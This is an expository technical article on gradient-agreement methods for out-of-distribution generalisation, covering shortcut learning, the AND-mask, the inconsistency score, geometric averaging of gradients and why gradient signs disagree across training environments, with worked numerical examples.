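# Gradient-agreement methods for out-of-distribution generalisation: AND-masking, geometric averaging of gradients and sign consistency

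## Environments, shortcuts and averaged gradients

Gradient-agreement methods train machine-learning models on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Ordinary training pools the sources and adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers its average error. A gradient-agreement method computes a separate direction for each source and changes the model only, or mainly, where those directions agree. The hope is that a pattern common to all the sources will also hold in a source that was not in the training data.

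Gradient-agreement methods aim for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means good performance on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts approaches to this goal into four families: aligning the features of different sources, simulating a change of source during training, diversifying the data, and constraining the solution. It counts gradient agreement among the constraints. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) argued for gradient agreement, starting from a criticism of averaging gradients. They also presented a simple version, the AND-mask, which blocks an update unless the gradients from enough sources agree on its direction.

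### Loss, gradient and descent

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss function scores a prediction against the correct label, giving zero for a perfect match and larger numbers for worse predictions. The model's loss on a dataset, L(θ), is the average of these scores. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), has one component per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. A small decrease in a parameter lowers the loss if its component is positive, and a small increase lowers it if the component is negative.

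Gradient descent repeats one small step many times:

new θ = old θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number. At each step, every parameter moves by η times its component of the gradient, in the opposite direction. Large networks are usually trained with the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full training set.

Training usually aims at empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, this average is a substitute for the real target, the expected loss over the distribution that produced the data. The substitute works well when the sample is large and future examples come from the same distribution. It is not guaranteed to work well when they come from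 a different one, though ERM has proved hard to beat there too.

### Where the data come from

An environment, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution and its own loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) notes that environments can differ in location, time, measuring circumstances and experimental conditions, among other things, and that researchers routinely discard this information. For example, the original NIST handwritten digits were collected from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, which is derived from NIST, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass and removes the evidence of what stays stable across writers.

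Suppose the labels survive, and there are d training environments. Write Lₑ for the loss in environment e. The pooled loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/d) Σₑ Lₑ(θ)

and because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, ∇L(θ) is just the mean of the d separate gradients. (ERM over pooled examples gives a bigger environment more weight. With environments of equal size the two averages are identical.)

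In domain generalisation, the OOD task for this set-up, a model learns from several labelled environments and is then tested on one it has never seen. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a model that trains on cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs and must then recognise dogs in real-world images. The model gets no data from the test environment during training, not even unlabelled images. What it learns can therefore carry over only if something stays the same across the training and test environments.

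The invariant mechanism is the relation between input and label that is the same in every environment. In the published version of their paper, Parascandolo and colleagues add a causal interpretation, in which the mechanism is the distribution of the label given the features that cause it. They expect this distribution to stay the same when circumstances change because it reflects a stable property of the physical world.

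A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training environments but may not do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter formal definition, in which the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in deployment. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Held-out scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

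Arjovsky and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. One training environment has s = 10 and the other s = 20. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. With both variables, the best weights are 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂, which are 0.09 and 0.91 where s = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where s = 20. Using both variables is far more accurate on the training data (at s = 10 the mean squared error is 0.91, against 10 for X₁ alone), so ERM puts nearly all the weight on X₂. If the instrument that records X₂ jammed at a million in a new environment, the prediction would be wrong by hundreds of thousands. The only sign of this risk in the training data is that the best weights differ slightly between the environments,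 with 0.91 on X₂ in one and 0.95 in the other.

### Two chess books

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the problem using two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the answers marked by coloured arrows and the other with handwritten solutions. A student could solve further puzzles from these books either by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows in one and read the handwriting in the other. Only learning chess would help with a third book that has no answers marked in it.

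In this story, chess is the invariant mechanism, and the arrows and the handwriting are two separate shortcuts. Each shortcut covers only part of the pooled data, but together they cover all of it, so a model that has both reaches a low loss without any chess. Parascandolo and colleagues call this a "patchwork" solution. Comparing the books gives a clue to what went wrong, because a student could learn chess from either book, but could learn about the arrows only from one and how to read the notes only from the other.

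The clue depends on the shortcuts differing between the books. If both books had arrows, following the arrows would look as universal as chess, and comparing the books could not separate the two. Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that this method assumes spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relation stays fixed. Gradient agreement needs the same assumption.

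Pooling data can also create a shortcut that exists in no single source. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot-control model on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. Given instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. Because the viewpoint never changes within a set, it carries information about the task only when the sets are combined, and then it identifies the task completely.

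Suppose two datasets do not overlap, and viewpoint and task are independent within each. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the datasets, measured as the sum of their entropies in bits. With no variety, the dependence is 1. With 12 bits, it falls to 0.25. Collecting more varied data can therefore remove much of this dependence without changing the training rule.

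It is unlikely to remove all of it, because people cannot always see the shortcuts. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) focuses on traces of JPEG compression, which people mostly cannot see, and notes that under ERM a network will learn any shortcut that helps with the training objective. Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

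### What an average keeps

At some point early in training on the chess books, puzzles from the arrow book produce a gradient with a large component for the parameters that detect arrows and close to nothing for those that read handwriting. Puzzles from the other book produce the reverse. If the two gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the next gradient descent step improves both arrow-following and handwriting-reading, although each appears in only one book's gradient.

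This is what Parascandolo and colleagues mean by calling the average a "logical OR". A sum is large if any of its terms is large, whereas a product is large only if all of its factors are, which would be closer to a logical AND. They trace the difficulty to computing each example's gradient independently, as if the dataset contained only that example, in which case every pattern looks relevant. Examples can then be compared only when their gradients are combined, and averaging discards the information about what each example contributed.

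The OR reading is a loose one, and taken literally it is unfair to averaging. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, used nearly the same arithmetic to explain why ordinary training generalises as well as it does. Take two examples, each of which the network could fit in two equally good ways, one peculiar to the example and one common to both. The summed gradient is

g = (part peculiar to the first) + 2 × (common part) + (part peculiar to the second)

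so the common direction gets twice the push. With m examples whose gradients all have the same length, the squared length of the sum grows like m² if they agree and only like m if they are at right angles. Averaging does reward agreement, then. Its weakness is that size can make up for a lack of it. If learning chess has a component of 1 in both books, and following arrows has a component of 3 in one book and 0 in the other, the averages are 1 and 1.5, and the arrows get the bigger update.

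Shortcuts tend to produce larger gradients than the mechanism does, at least early in training. For a small step, the pooled loss falls by about η times the sum of the squared components of the average gradient, and no other step of the same length gives a larger first-order fall. Descent on the average gradient therefore changes most whatever lowers the pooled loss fastest at that moment, which is usually an easy pattern rather than a hard one. Once the easy patterns have brought the loss down, the gradients shrink and training stops, with little pressure left to find the mechanism.

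In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a two-layer network learns a shortcut first in one simple case. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, but a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all examples. The network learns this shortcut exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on those where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

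However, the theorem assumes that the exceptions become vanishingly rare. With a fixed share of exceptions, the same authors have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. Other experiments also suggest that shortcuts delay learning of the true rule more than they prevent it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks learn a digit's colour, the shortcut, rapidly at the start of training, and that the digit's category becomes dominant only later. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks can learn core and spurious features at the same time, and that easier spurious features slow the learning of core features.

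Parascandolo and colleagues built a dataset in which the delay is close to permanent. Two input coordinates place each example on one of two intertwined spirals, and the spiral gives the label in every environment. Another 32 coordinates hold a shortcut, a random direction that is specific to each environment and reverses with the label. With 32 environments, these directions are almost surely linearly independent, so a single linear rule can fit them all and classify the pooled data perfectly. Ordinary training, with the standard regularisers, did no better than chance on test data with fresh random shortcuts. The average gradient contained the signal from the spirals, at a correlation of about 0.4, but the signal from the shortcuts was much stronger. Ordinary training first succeeded with 1,024 environments, which is far more than one linear rule in 32 dimensions could be expected to fit,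 and few real datasets have that many.

### Nine numbers

A small example makes the loss of information concrete. A model has three parameters, a, b and c, and trains on three environments. At some point in training the gradient components are these:

| Parameter | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
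| c | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.63 |

For a, the environments agree on the sign and size of the gradient. For b, they agree on the sign, but environment 3 supplies 93% of the total. For c, two environments agree and the third has a small gradient of the opposite sign.

Gradient descent uses only the last column. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers a and b by 0.1 each and c by 0.063. To first order, the change in a lowers the losses in environments 1, 2 and 3 by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, and the change in b lowers them by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.28. Each change lowers the pooled loss by 0.1, so the two are equivalent under ERM. The change in c lowers the losses in environments 1 and 2 by 0.063 each but raises the loss in environment 3 by 0.006, an increase that the average does not show.

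These gradients are not quite enough to show that b is the shortcut and a the mechanism. Environment 3 might contain harder examples of a genuine pattern, on which the model still has the most to learn, and the small negative entry for c might be noise from a small batch. Still, the nine components contain information about agreement that is lost in the three averages, and a rule that used all nine could treat a, b and c differently. Can combining the gradients differently lead to solutions that hold in new environments?

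## Consistent minima and the geometric mean

A low pooled loss does not show that a solution is good, because a patchwork of shortcuts can bring the loss to zero. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore took their standard for a good solution from the physicist David Deutsch's principle that good explanations are hard to vary. An explanation is easy to vary if its details can change and it still fits the facts. For example, a student who solves one chess book by its arrows and the other by its handwritten notes can forget how to read the notes and do just as well on the first book, whereas a student who plays chess would get worse at both books after forgetting how the knight moves.

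### Scoring a minimum

The inconsistency score quantifies this idea. It starts from a small tolerance ε and a minimum θ* that training has reached on the pooled data.

1. Take an environment A and collect all the parameter settings that are about as good as θ* there. A setting θ belongs to this region, N_A, if a continuous path leads to it from θ* and the loss L_A stays within ε of L_A(θ*) along the whole path.
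2. Take another environment B and find the setting in N_A whose loss in B is furthest from L_A(θ*).
3. Repeat this for every ordered pair of environments and keep the largest difference.

In symbols, the score is

I(θ*) = max over pairs (A, B) of max over θ in N_A of |L_B(θ) − L_A(θ*)|

This is the formula in the published version. The preprint subtracts L_A(θ) instead, which changes the score by at most ε because L_A varies so little inside the region. If the score is low, any parameter change that doesn't raise the loss in one environment raises it only slightly in the others. The path condition keeps the comparison local, so an unrelated solution elsewhere in parameter space does not raise the score of θ*.

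Invariant Learning Consistency (ILC) applies the score to a training method rather than to a single minimum. Training starts from random parameters and runs on the pooled data until they converge. ILC is the negative of the final parameters' expected score over these random starts, so higher is better. Changing either the model or the training algorithm can raise it.

### A patchwork of two neurons

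Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate a bad score with a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = u₁ σ(100x − 45) + u₂ σ(100x − 75)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1 as z passes zero. The target function is a staircase. It is 0 up to x = 0.4, climbs to 1 at x = 0.5, stays there until 0.7, and climbs to 2 at 0.8. Environment A contains the inputs below 0.5 and environment B the inputs from 0.5 to 1. With u₁ = u₂ = 1, the first neuron switches on near 0.45 and supplies the lower step, and the second switches on near 0.75 and supplies the upper one. The mean squared error is about 0.003 in each environment. (The text of the paper has −50 where its figure has −45, but −45 fits much better.)

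Changing u₂ from 1 to −0.5 raises the error in B from 0.003 to about 1.1. The error in A stays the same because the second neuron's output there is below 10⁻¹⁰. With u₂ = 1,001, the error in B is nearly half a million and the error in A has still not visibly changed. The network's inconsistency score is therefore very large. Parascandolo and colleagues take this as a sign that the score behaves as it should, since nobody would expect such a patchwork to generalise out of distribution.

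The example is not clear-cut, though, because the staircase is the same function in both environments. By the paper's own definition it is the invariant mechanism, and the network reproduces it closely over the whole range. The score is high because one of the neurons matters only in B. Any model that keeps separate weights for special circumstances will score badly for the same reason, even if it handles those circumstances correctly. If only one of the chess books had puzzles that involve castling, knowing how to castle would look as inconsistent as reading the notes.

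The opposite error is also possible. Because the score uses only the losses of the training environments, a model that relies on a shortcut common to all of them can have a low score. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) uses a similar quantity, the "transfer measure", which also includes the new environment, or target domain. It compares how far a model's loss is from the best possible loss in the source and target domains, and takes the largest gap over a neighbourhood of parameter settings. Computing it requires data from the target. *Moment Alignment* (2025) bounds it using differences in loss, gradient and curvature between pairs of domains. Such a bound has to assume that the target somewhat resembles the domains in the pairs, because training data do not limit how different a new environment can be.

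### Curvature and flat directions

Close to a minimum, the score depends on how steeply each environment's loss rises. With one parameter and a minimum at θ = 0, the loss is approximately its value at the minimum plus ½λθ², where the curvature λ is the second derivative of the loss. With n parameters, the second derivatives form an n × n matrix called the Hessian, H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which gradient component i changes as parameter j increases. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, the parameters do not interact, and the diagonal entries are their curvatures. Otherwise, there are still n perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently, and the curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of H.

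Suppose two environments, A and B, both have zero loss at θ = 0, with curvature 1 in A and 20 in B. The region around the minimum in A contains every θ with ½θ² ≤ ε. At its edge θ² = 2ε, so the score, which is the loss in B at that point, is ½ × 20 × 2ε = 20ε. The preprint's formula gives 19ε.

The same reasoning works for many parameters if both Hessians are diagonal. The tolerance ε acts as a budget of extra loss in A, and the way to do most damage in B is to spend all of it on the parameter where B's curvature is largest relative to A's. Write rᵢ for the larger curvature of parameter i divided by the smaller. Then

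I(θ*) = ε × (the largest rᵢ)

This formula holds only if the loss is zero in both environments at the minimum. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) call this a strong assumption and show that, without it, the score also includes the difference between the two environments' losses at θ*.

The ratio is a problem when a direction has zero curvature in one environment and positive curvature in another, because the score is then infinite. Parascandolo and colleagues note this and treat it as a sanity check on the definition, but large networks have very many almost flat directions. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian of a small GPT-style text model and found a largest eigenvalue of about 217, with most of the others near zero.

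Some of these directions do not matter for the score. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that a network's symmetries force many eigenvalues to be exactly zero, whatever the data. For one kind of network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, the number of these zero eigenvalues grows with the square of the network's width. The loss is flat along the corresponding directions in every environment, so moving along them does no harm.

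Others depend on the data. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved trained networks along their flat directions while holding the outputs nearly fixed on a chosen set of inputs. In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, a 1.3% change in the weights kept accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, within one percentage point of the original. Yet the network's internal representations resembled the original's less than an untrained network's did. Among the other altered networks, a small memory network became less robust to disturbances, and a simulated fly that tracks odours did better than the original when the odour was sparse or the wind shifted. Huang and colleagues warn that matching outputs on the chosen inputs does not guarantee matching outputs elsewhere, particularly under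 distribution shift. They also found that the share of nearly flat directions grows with network width.

Huang and colleagues did not compare environments in the sense used here, so their results do not give a value for the score. They do suggest that in a large network the score will mostly reflect whichever direction happens to be flattest in one environment and not in another. With millions of directions, nearly every minimum might score very badly, and the score would then do little to distinguish good minima from bad ones.

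Whether that happens is an empirical question, and Parascandolo and colleagues never measure the score on a trained network. Their experiments report accuracies, losses and correlations between gradients. The closest measurement comes from Ramé and colleagues, who used Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in both training environments, more reliably in one than in the other, but misleads at test time. After ordinary training, the squared difference between the diagonals of the two environments' Hessians was 0.29, and test accuracy was 14.0%. After training with a penalty that matches the variance of the gradients across environments, the difference was 0.00027 and the accuracy 71.2%, close to the 75% that a classifier using shape perfectly would get. This fits the idea that consistent minima generalise better. But the result comes from a single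 synthetic dataset, and the penalty also closed the gap between the environments' losses. The squared difference also doesn't measure the ratio between curvatures. Curvatures of 0.001 and 0.02 add less than 0.0004 to it, although their ratio is 20.

### Two ways to average a Hessian

Pooling the data averages the losses, and therefore the Hessians, which can hide disagreement between environments. Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate this with two environments of opposite shapes. A has the diagonal Hessian diag(0.05, 1), so its loss is nearly flat in the first parameter and steep in the second. B has diag(1, 0.05), the reverse. The arithmetic mean is diag(0.525, 0.525), which gives a round bowl. Two environments that both had this Hessian would produce the same average.

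For each parameter, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two curvatures, which here is √0.05 ≈ 0.224. For the two environments that agree, it would stay at 0.525. A gap between the arithmetic and geometric means is therefore a sign of conflict. Parascandolo and colleagues compare the two means through their determinants, which for diagonal matrices are the products of the diagonal entries. They also draw each Hessian as an ellipse whose half-axes are the square roots of the curvatures, so its area is π times the square root of the determinant.

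| Hessian | First curvature | Second curvature | Determinant | Area of ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.276 | 1.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.050 | 0.70 |

The determinants of the two means differ by a factor of 5.5 and the areas by a factor of 2.3. The paper's caption states that the arithmetic mean has 5 times the volume, but that is roughly the ratio of the determinants. The appendix repeats the mistake with a more extreme pair, in which 0.01 replaces 0.05. The caption there gives a factor of 25 for the volume, but the areas differ by a factor of 5.

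For non-diagonal Hessians, the paper uses the Karcher mean, which is the matrix X for which the matrix logarithms of H_A⁻¹X and H_B⁻¹X sum to zero. If H_A and H_B are single numbers, this condition becomes log(X/H_A) + log(X/H_B) = 0, which gives X = √(H_A H_B), the ordinary geometric mean.

The determinants also give an upper bound on the inconsistency score. For a parameter with curvature ratio r, some algebra gives

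(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)² = (r + 1)² / (4r)

The right-hand side is greater than r/4, so r is less than 4 times the squared ratio of the means. This holds for the parameter with the largest r, which determines the score. The ratio of the determinants is the product of the ratios of the means over all parameters. None of these factors is below 1, so the product is at least as large as the factor for the worst parameter. Therefore

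I(θ*) ≤ 4ε × (det of arithmetic mean / det of geometric mean)²

The paper prints a factor of 2 in the bound instead of 4, which makes the statement false. For one parameter with curvatures 1 and 20, the arithmetic and geometric means are 10.5 and 4.47, so the printed bound is about 11ε, while the score is 20ε, or 19ε by the preprint's formula. The corrected bound is 22ε. The proof bounds the square root of the score with a factor of 2, which becomes 4 when squared. With a single parameter, the printed bound fails when one curvature is more than about 2.4 times the other. It happens to hold in the example with two opposite environments because both parameters contribute to the determinants.

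The looseness of the bound matters more than the correction. The score depends only on the worst parameter, but the determinants multiply the disagreements of all the parameters. If 1,000 parameters each had twice as much curvature in one environment as in the other, the score would be 2ε and the bound about 10⁵¹ε. The bound therefore explains why a geometric mean is related to consistency, but it is too loose to be useful for a network of realistic size. It does hold without the diagonal assumption, because a change of coordinates can make any two Hessians with positive eigenvalues diagonal at the same time.

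### From curvatures to gradients

Nobody can compute the geometric mean of the Hessians of a large network at every training step. Parascandolo and colleagues get around this with an identity. Suppose that all d environments have a minimum at the same θ*, and that their Hessians are diagonal with positive entries. Near θ*, the gradient component of a parameter in environment e is then λₑD, where λₑ is its curvature in that environment and D is its distance from the minimum. D is the same everywhere, so it comes out of the root:

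(λ₁D × λ₂D × … × λ_dD)^(1/d) = (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_d)^(1/d) × D

The left-hand side is the geometric mean of the gradients, and the right-hand side is the gradient of a loss whose curvature is the geometric mean of the curvatures. If the parameter is below its minimum, every component is negative, so the rule takes the geometric mean of the absolute values and restores the minus sign. Taking the geometric mean of the gradients component by component is therefore equivalent to descending the geometric mean of the loss surfaces, and it needs no second derivatives. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) start from the same derivation and assumptions about the Hessians.

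The geometric mean slows training where the environments disagree. With curvatures of 0.05 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary gradient descent takes 16 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the minimum, and the geometric mean takes 39. If both curvatures were 0.525, each rule would take 16 steps.

However, both rules end up at the same minimum. Parascandolo and colleagues write that the geometric mean increases consistency in the convex quadratic case, but that case has only one minimum, and its consistency score does not depend on how training got there. The benefit has to come from something the derivation does not cover, such as the many minima of a real network. If training moves more slowly along inconsistent directions, it may reach a consistent minimum first. This is plausible but unproven, because real loss surfaces are much more complicated than the one in the proof.

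The assumptions are also doubtful for modern networks. Parascandolo and colleagues cite evidence that diagonal entries dominate the Hessian at the end of training. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested on language models the weaker assumption that parameters interact only within a layer. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they multiplied the Hessian by random vectors, with and without the interactions between layers. Omitting these interactions produced an error 94% as large as the correct result, and in a fine-tuned coding model the error was 121%. A diagonal Hessian has no interactions between layers, so these Hessians are far from diagonal in this sense. The older evidence may still be right about individual entries, because a vast number of small off-diagonal entries can add up to more than the diagonal.

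Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. They call the result only indicative because they do not know what data the model was trained on. Ramé and colleagues defend the assumption of positive curvature by citing earlier work in which large negative eigenvalues disappeared within a few training steps. If the environments do not share a minimum for a parameter, its gradients have opposite signs everywhere between the environments' best values, and D is no longer a common factor.

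### The geometric mean in practice

The rule works as its inventors intended on the nine gradients from the previous section. For parameter a, the gradients 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 1.00, the same as their average. For b, the gradients 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 also average 1.00, but their geometric mean is only 0.30. With a learning rate of 0.1, a still moves by 0.1, while b moves by 0.03. The geometric mean has no useful definition for parameter c, whose gradients have mixed signs, so Parascandolo and colleagues propose treating it as zero. In the chess example, the average gradient was larger for the arrows (3 and 0) than for chess (1 and 1), but the geometric mean is 0 for the arrows and 1 for chess.

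The geometric mean for the arrows is zero because a product with a zero factor is zero. If 49 environments have a gradient of 1 and the 50th has exactly 0, the parameter does not move. If the 50th gradient were one millionth, the geometric mean would be 0.76. Exact zeros are common in networks with ReLU neurons, because a neuron that is off for every example in a batch passes no gradient to its incoming weights. The geometric mean can block correct learning as well as shortcuts. In the staircase network, the weight u₂ has almost no gradient in A because the second neuron is off there. The geometric mean would nearly freeze u₂, and the network would never learn the upper step.

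The geometric mean is also awkward to compute. Multiplying 32 gradients of 0.001 gives 10⁻⁹⁶, which is far too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero even though the geometric mean is 0.001. Averaging the logarithms of the gradients' sizes and then exponentiating the result avoids this problem. This takes more computation than a plain average, and zeros need separate treatment because they have no logarithm.

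The most damaging problem comes from the optimiser, because most large networks train with Adam or a relative of it, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Adam keeps one running average of a component and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradients of a and b stay the same for many steps, Adam divides 1.00 by 1.00 for a and 0.30 by 0.30 for b. Both parameters then move by the same amount, which cancels the reduction that the geometric mean gave b. Some of the reduction survives if the amount of disagreement changes from step to step, and a rule that shrank the update after Adam's division would keep all of it. But a geometric mean that goes into Adam in the usual way differs from the plain average mainly in which components are zero. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore designed the AND-mask to keep the average gradient,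 which takes little compute, and to use agreement in sign only to decide which components to set to zero.

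## Why gradient signs disagree

The geometric mean works only when all the gradients for a parameter have the same sign. For parameter c in the running example, the gradients are 1.0, 1.0 and −0.1. Their product is −0.1, and its real cube root is −0.46. A descent step using this value would increase c, whereas a step using the average gradient of 0.63, or the gradient from either of the first two environments, would decrease it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the losses in environments 1 and 2 would each rise by 0.046, while the loss in environment 3 would fall by 0.005.

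The sign of a product depends on whether the number of negative factors is odd or even, not on which sign is in the majority. With an even number of environments, the geometric mean may not be a real number. If a fourth environment also had a gradient of 1.0, the product would still be −0.1, which has no real fourth root.

Parascandolo and colleagues fix the rule by setting the result to zero whenever the signs disagree, so c does not change. An advantage of this choice is continuity. If the third gradient of c shrank from 0.1 to 0, the geometric mean would fall from 0.46 to 0, and it would stay at 0 once that gradient turned negative. But the rule is strict. Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that it changes a parameter only when its gradients are all positive or all negative, which is 2 of the 8 possible sign patterns with three environments and 2 of 1,024 with ten.

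Freezing a parameter makes sense if its gradient signs disagree because the environments have different best values for it. But the shape of the loss, interactions between parameters, or too small a batch can also make signs disagree, even when one solution is optimal for every environment.

### Different minima

With a single parameter and quadratic losses, the gradients of two environments have opposite signs only when the parameter is between the values that minimise each environment's loss. The minimum of the pooled loss always lies in that interval, so ordinary training ends where the signs disagree. A rule that updates the parameter only when all signs agree stops at the edge of the interval.

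The interval can be very narrow. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If a model predicts Y from the shortcut X₂ alone, the best weight is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. When training starts from a weight of 0, the gradient signs agree until the weight reaches 0.952, so they disagree only when the model has almost finished learning the shortcut.

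With unlimited data, the best weight for a model that uses X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. With 1,000 examples per environment, each fitted weight has a standard error of 0.032, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.045, about twice the gap of 0.023 between the true best weights for X₂. The signs could therefore disagree over a wider interval for X₁, the cause, than for X₂, the shortcut.

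### A shared minimum

Gradient signs cannot disagree under the assumptions behind the geometric mean of gradients, which are that all environments share a minimum and have diagonal Hessians with positive entries. Each gradient component is then a positive curvature times the parameter's signed distance from the minimum. That distance is the same in every environment, so the signs always match.

The derivation of the geometric mean therefore covers only cases where the gradients have the same sign. Setting the result to zero when the signs differ is a separate decision that needs its own justification.

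Parascandolo and colleagues describe sign disagreement as something that can occur when the loss is not convex. (On a convex loss, moving in a straight line towards a minimum never raises the loss.) A one-parameter example shows how. Let the losses be

L_A(θ) = θ² and L_B(θ) = θ²(θ − 2)²

The losses L_A and L_B are both zero at θ = 0, but L_B is also zero at θ = 2, with a hump between the two points. At θ = 1.5 the gradient is 3 for L_A and −1.5 for L_B, and the signs disagree everywhere between 1 and 2. The average gradient is positive for every positive θ, so ordinary gradient descent starting at 1.5 passes over the hump in L_B and reaches the shared minimum at 0. The full-agreement rule stays at 1.5 because it makes no update where the signs disagree.

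Convexity isn't enough to prevent this, though. Take two environments whose losses are ½θᵀHθ, with the Hessians

H_A = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and H_B = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

Both Hessians have eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, so both losses are convex with their only minimum at zero. The gradient is Hθ. At θ = (0.5, 1), it is (1.4, 1.45) in A and (−0.4, 0.55) in B, so the first components have opposite signs. The first parameter's own error contributes 0.5 to this component in each environment. The second parameter's error contributes 0.9 in A and −0.9 in B, which reverses the sign in B. In about 93% of directions from the minimum, at least one of the two components has opposite signs in A and B.

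In this example, the average gradient gives the right direction even though the signs disagree. The average of the two Hessians is the identity matrix, so the average gradient, (0.5, 1), points directly away from the minimum, and a descent step moves straight towards it. Requiring full agreement slows training because only the second parameter moves at first. Once that parameter has fallen to about 0.56, the first components of the gradients also agree in sign, and small steps then take both parameters to the minimum at zero.

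It doesn't always get there. Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, analyse a least-squares problem with two terms, which can stand for two environments:

L_A(x) = (1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂)² and L_B(x) = (−0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂)²

Their version has an adjustable number ε between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 here. Both losses are convex and zero at the origin. At (1, 1) the gradients are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so their signs disagree in both components and the parameters don't move, although descent along the average gradient, (1, 1), would go straight to the origin. The same sign disagreement stops them throughout the cone where x₂/x₁ is between 1/3 and 3.

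Starting outside the cone, where the signs agree, rarely helps. The average gradient shrinks the difference between x₁ and x₂ four times as fast as it shrinks their sum, so training moves into the cone. With small steps, the full-agreement rule stops before reaching the origin unless training starts where x₁ + x₂ = 0. Adding 0.1(x₁² + x₂²) to both losses makes the origin the only minimum in each environment, but the gradients at (1, 1) still have opposite signs.

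### The choice of coordinates

The two environments with opposite interactions disagree only because of the axes. Replace θ₁ and θ₂ by u = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and v = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The Hessians become diag(1.9, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1.9). They are diagonal, so the signs can no longer disagree anywhere. At the same point as before, the gradients are:

| Environment | Original axes | Turned axes |
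|---|---|---|
| A | (1.40, 1.45) | (2.02, −0.04) |
| B | (−0.40, 0.55) | (0.11, −0.67) |

Rotating the axes does not change the model, the data or the losses. The inconsistency score also stays at 19ε, because it is defined only in terms of losses and paths between parameter settings. Rotation can also create sign disagreements. The earlier pair of Hessians, diag(0.05, 1) and diag(1, 0.05), never produces one on the original axes, but produces one in most directions on axes rotated by 45 degrees, while the score remains 20ε. Sign agreement therefore does not measure consistency in the sense of the score. Only a narrow set of coordinate changes always preserves sign agreement, such as renumbering the parameters, reversing the sign of one parameter in every environment, or rescaling it by a positive factor.

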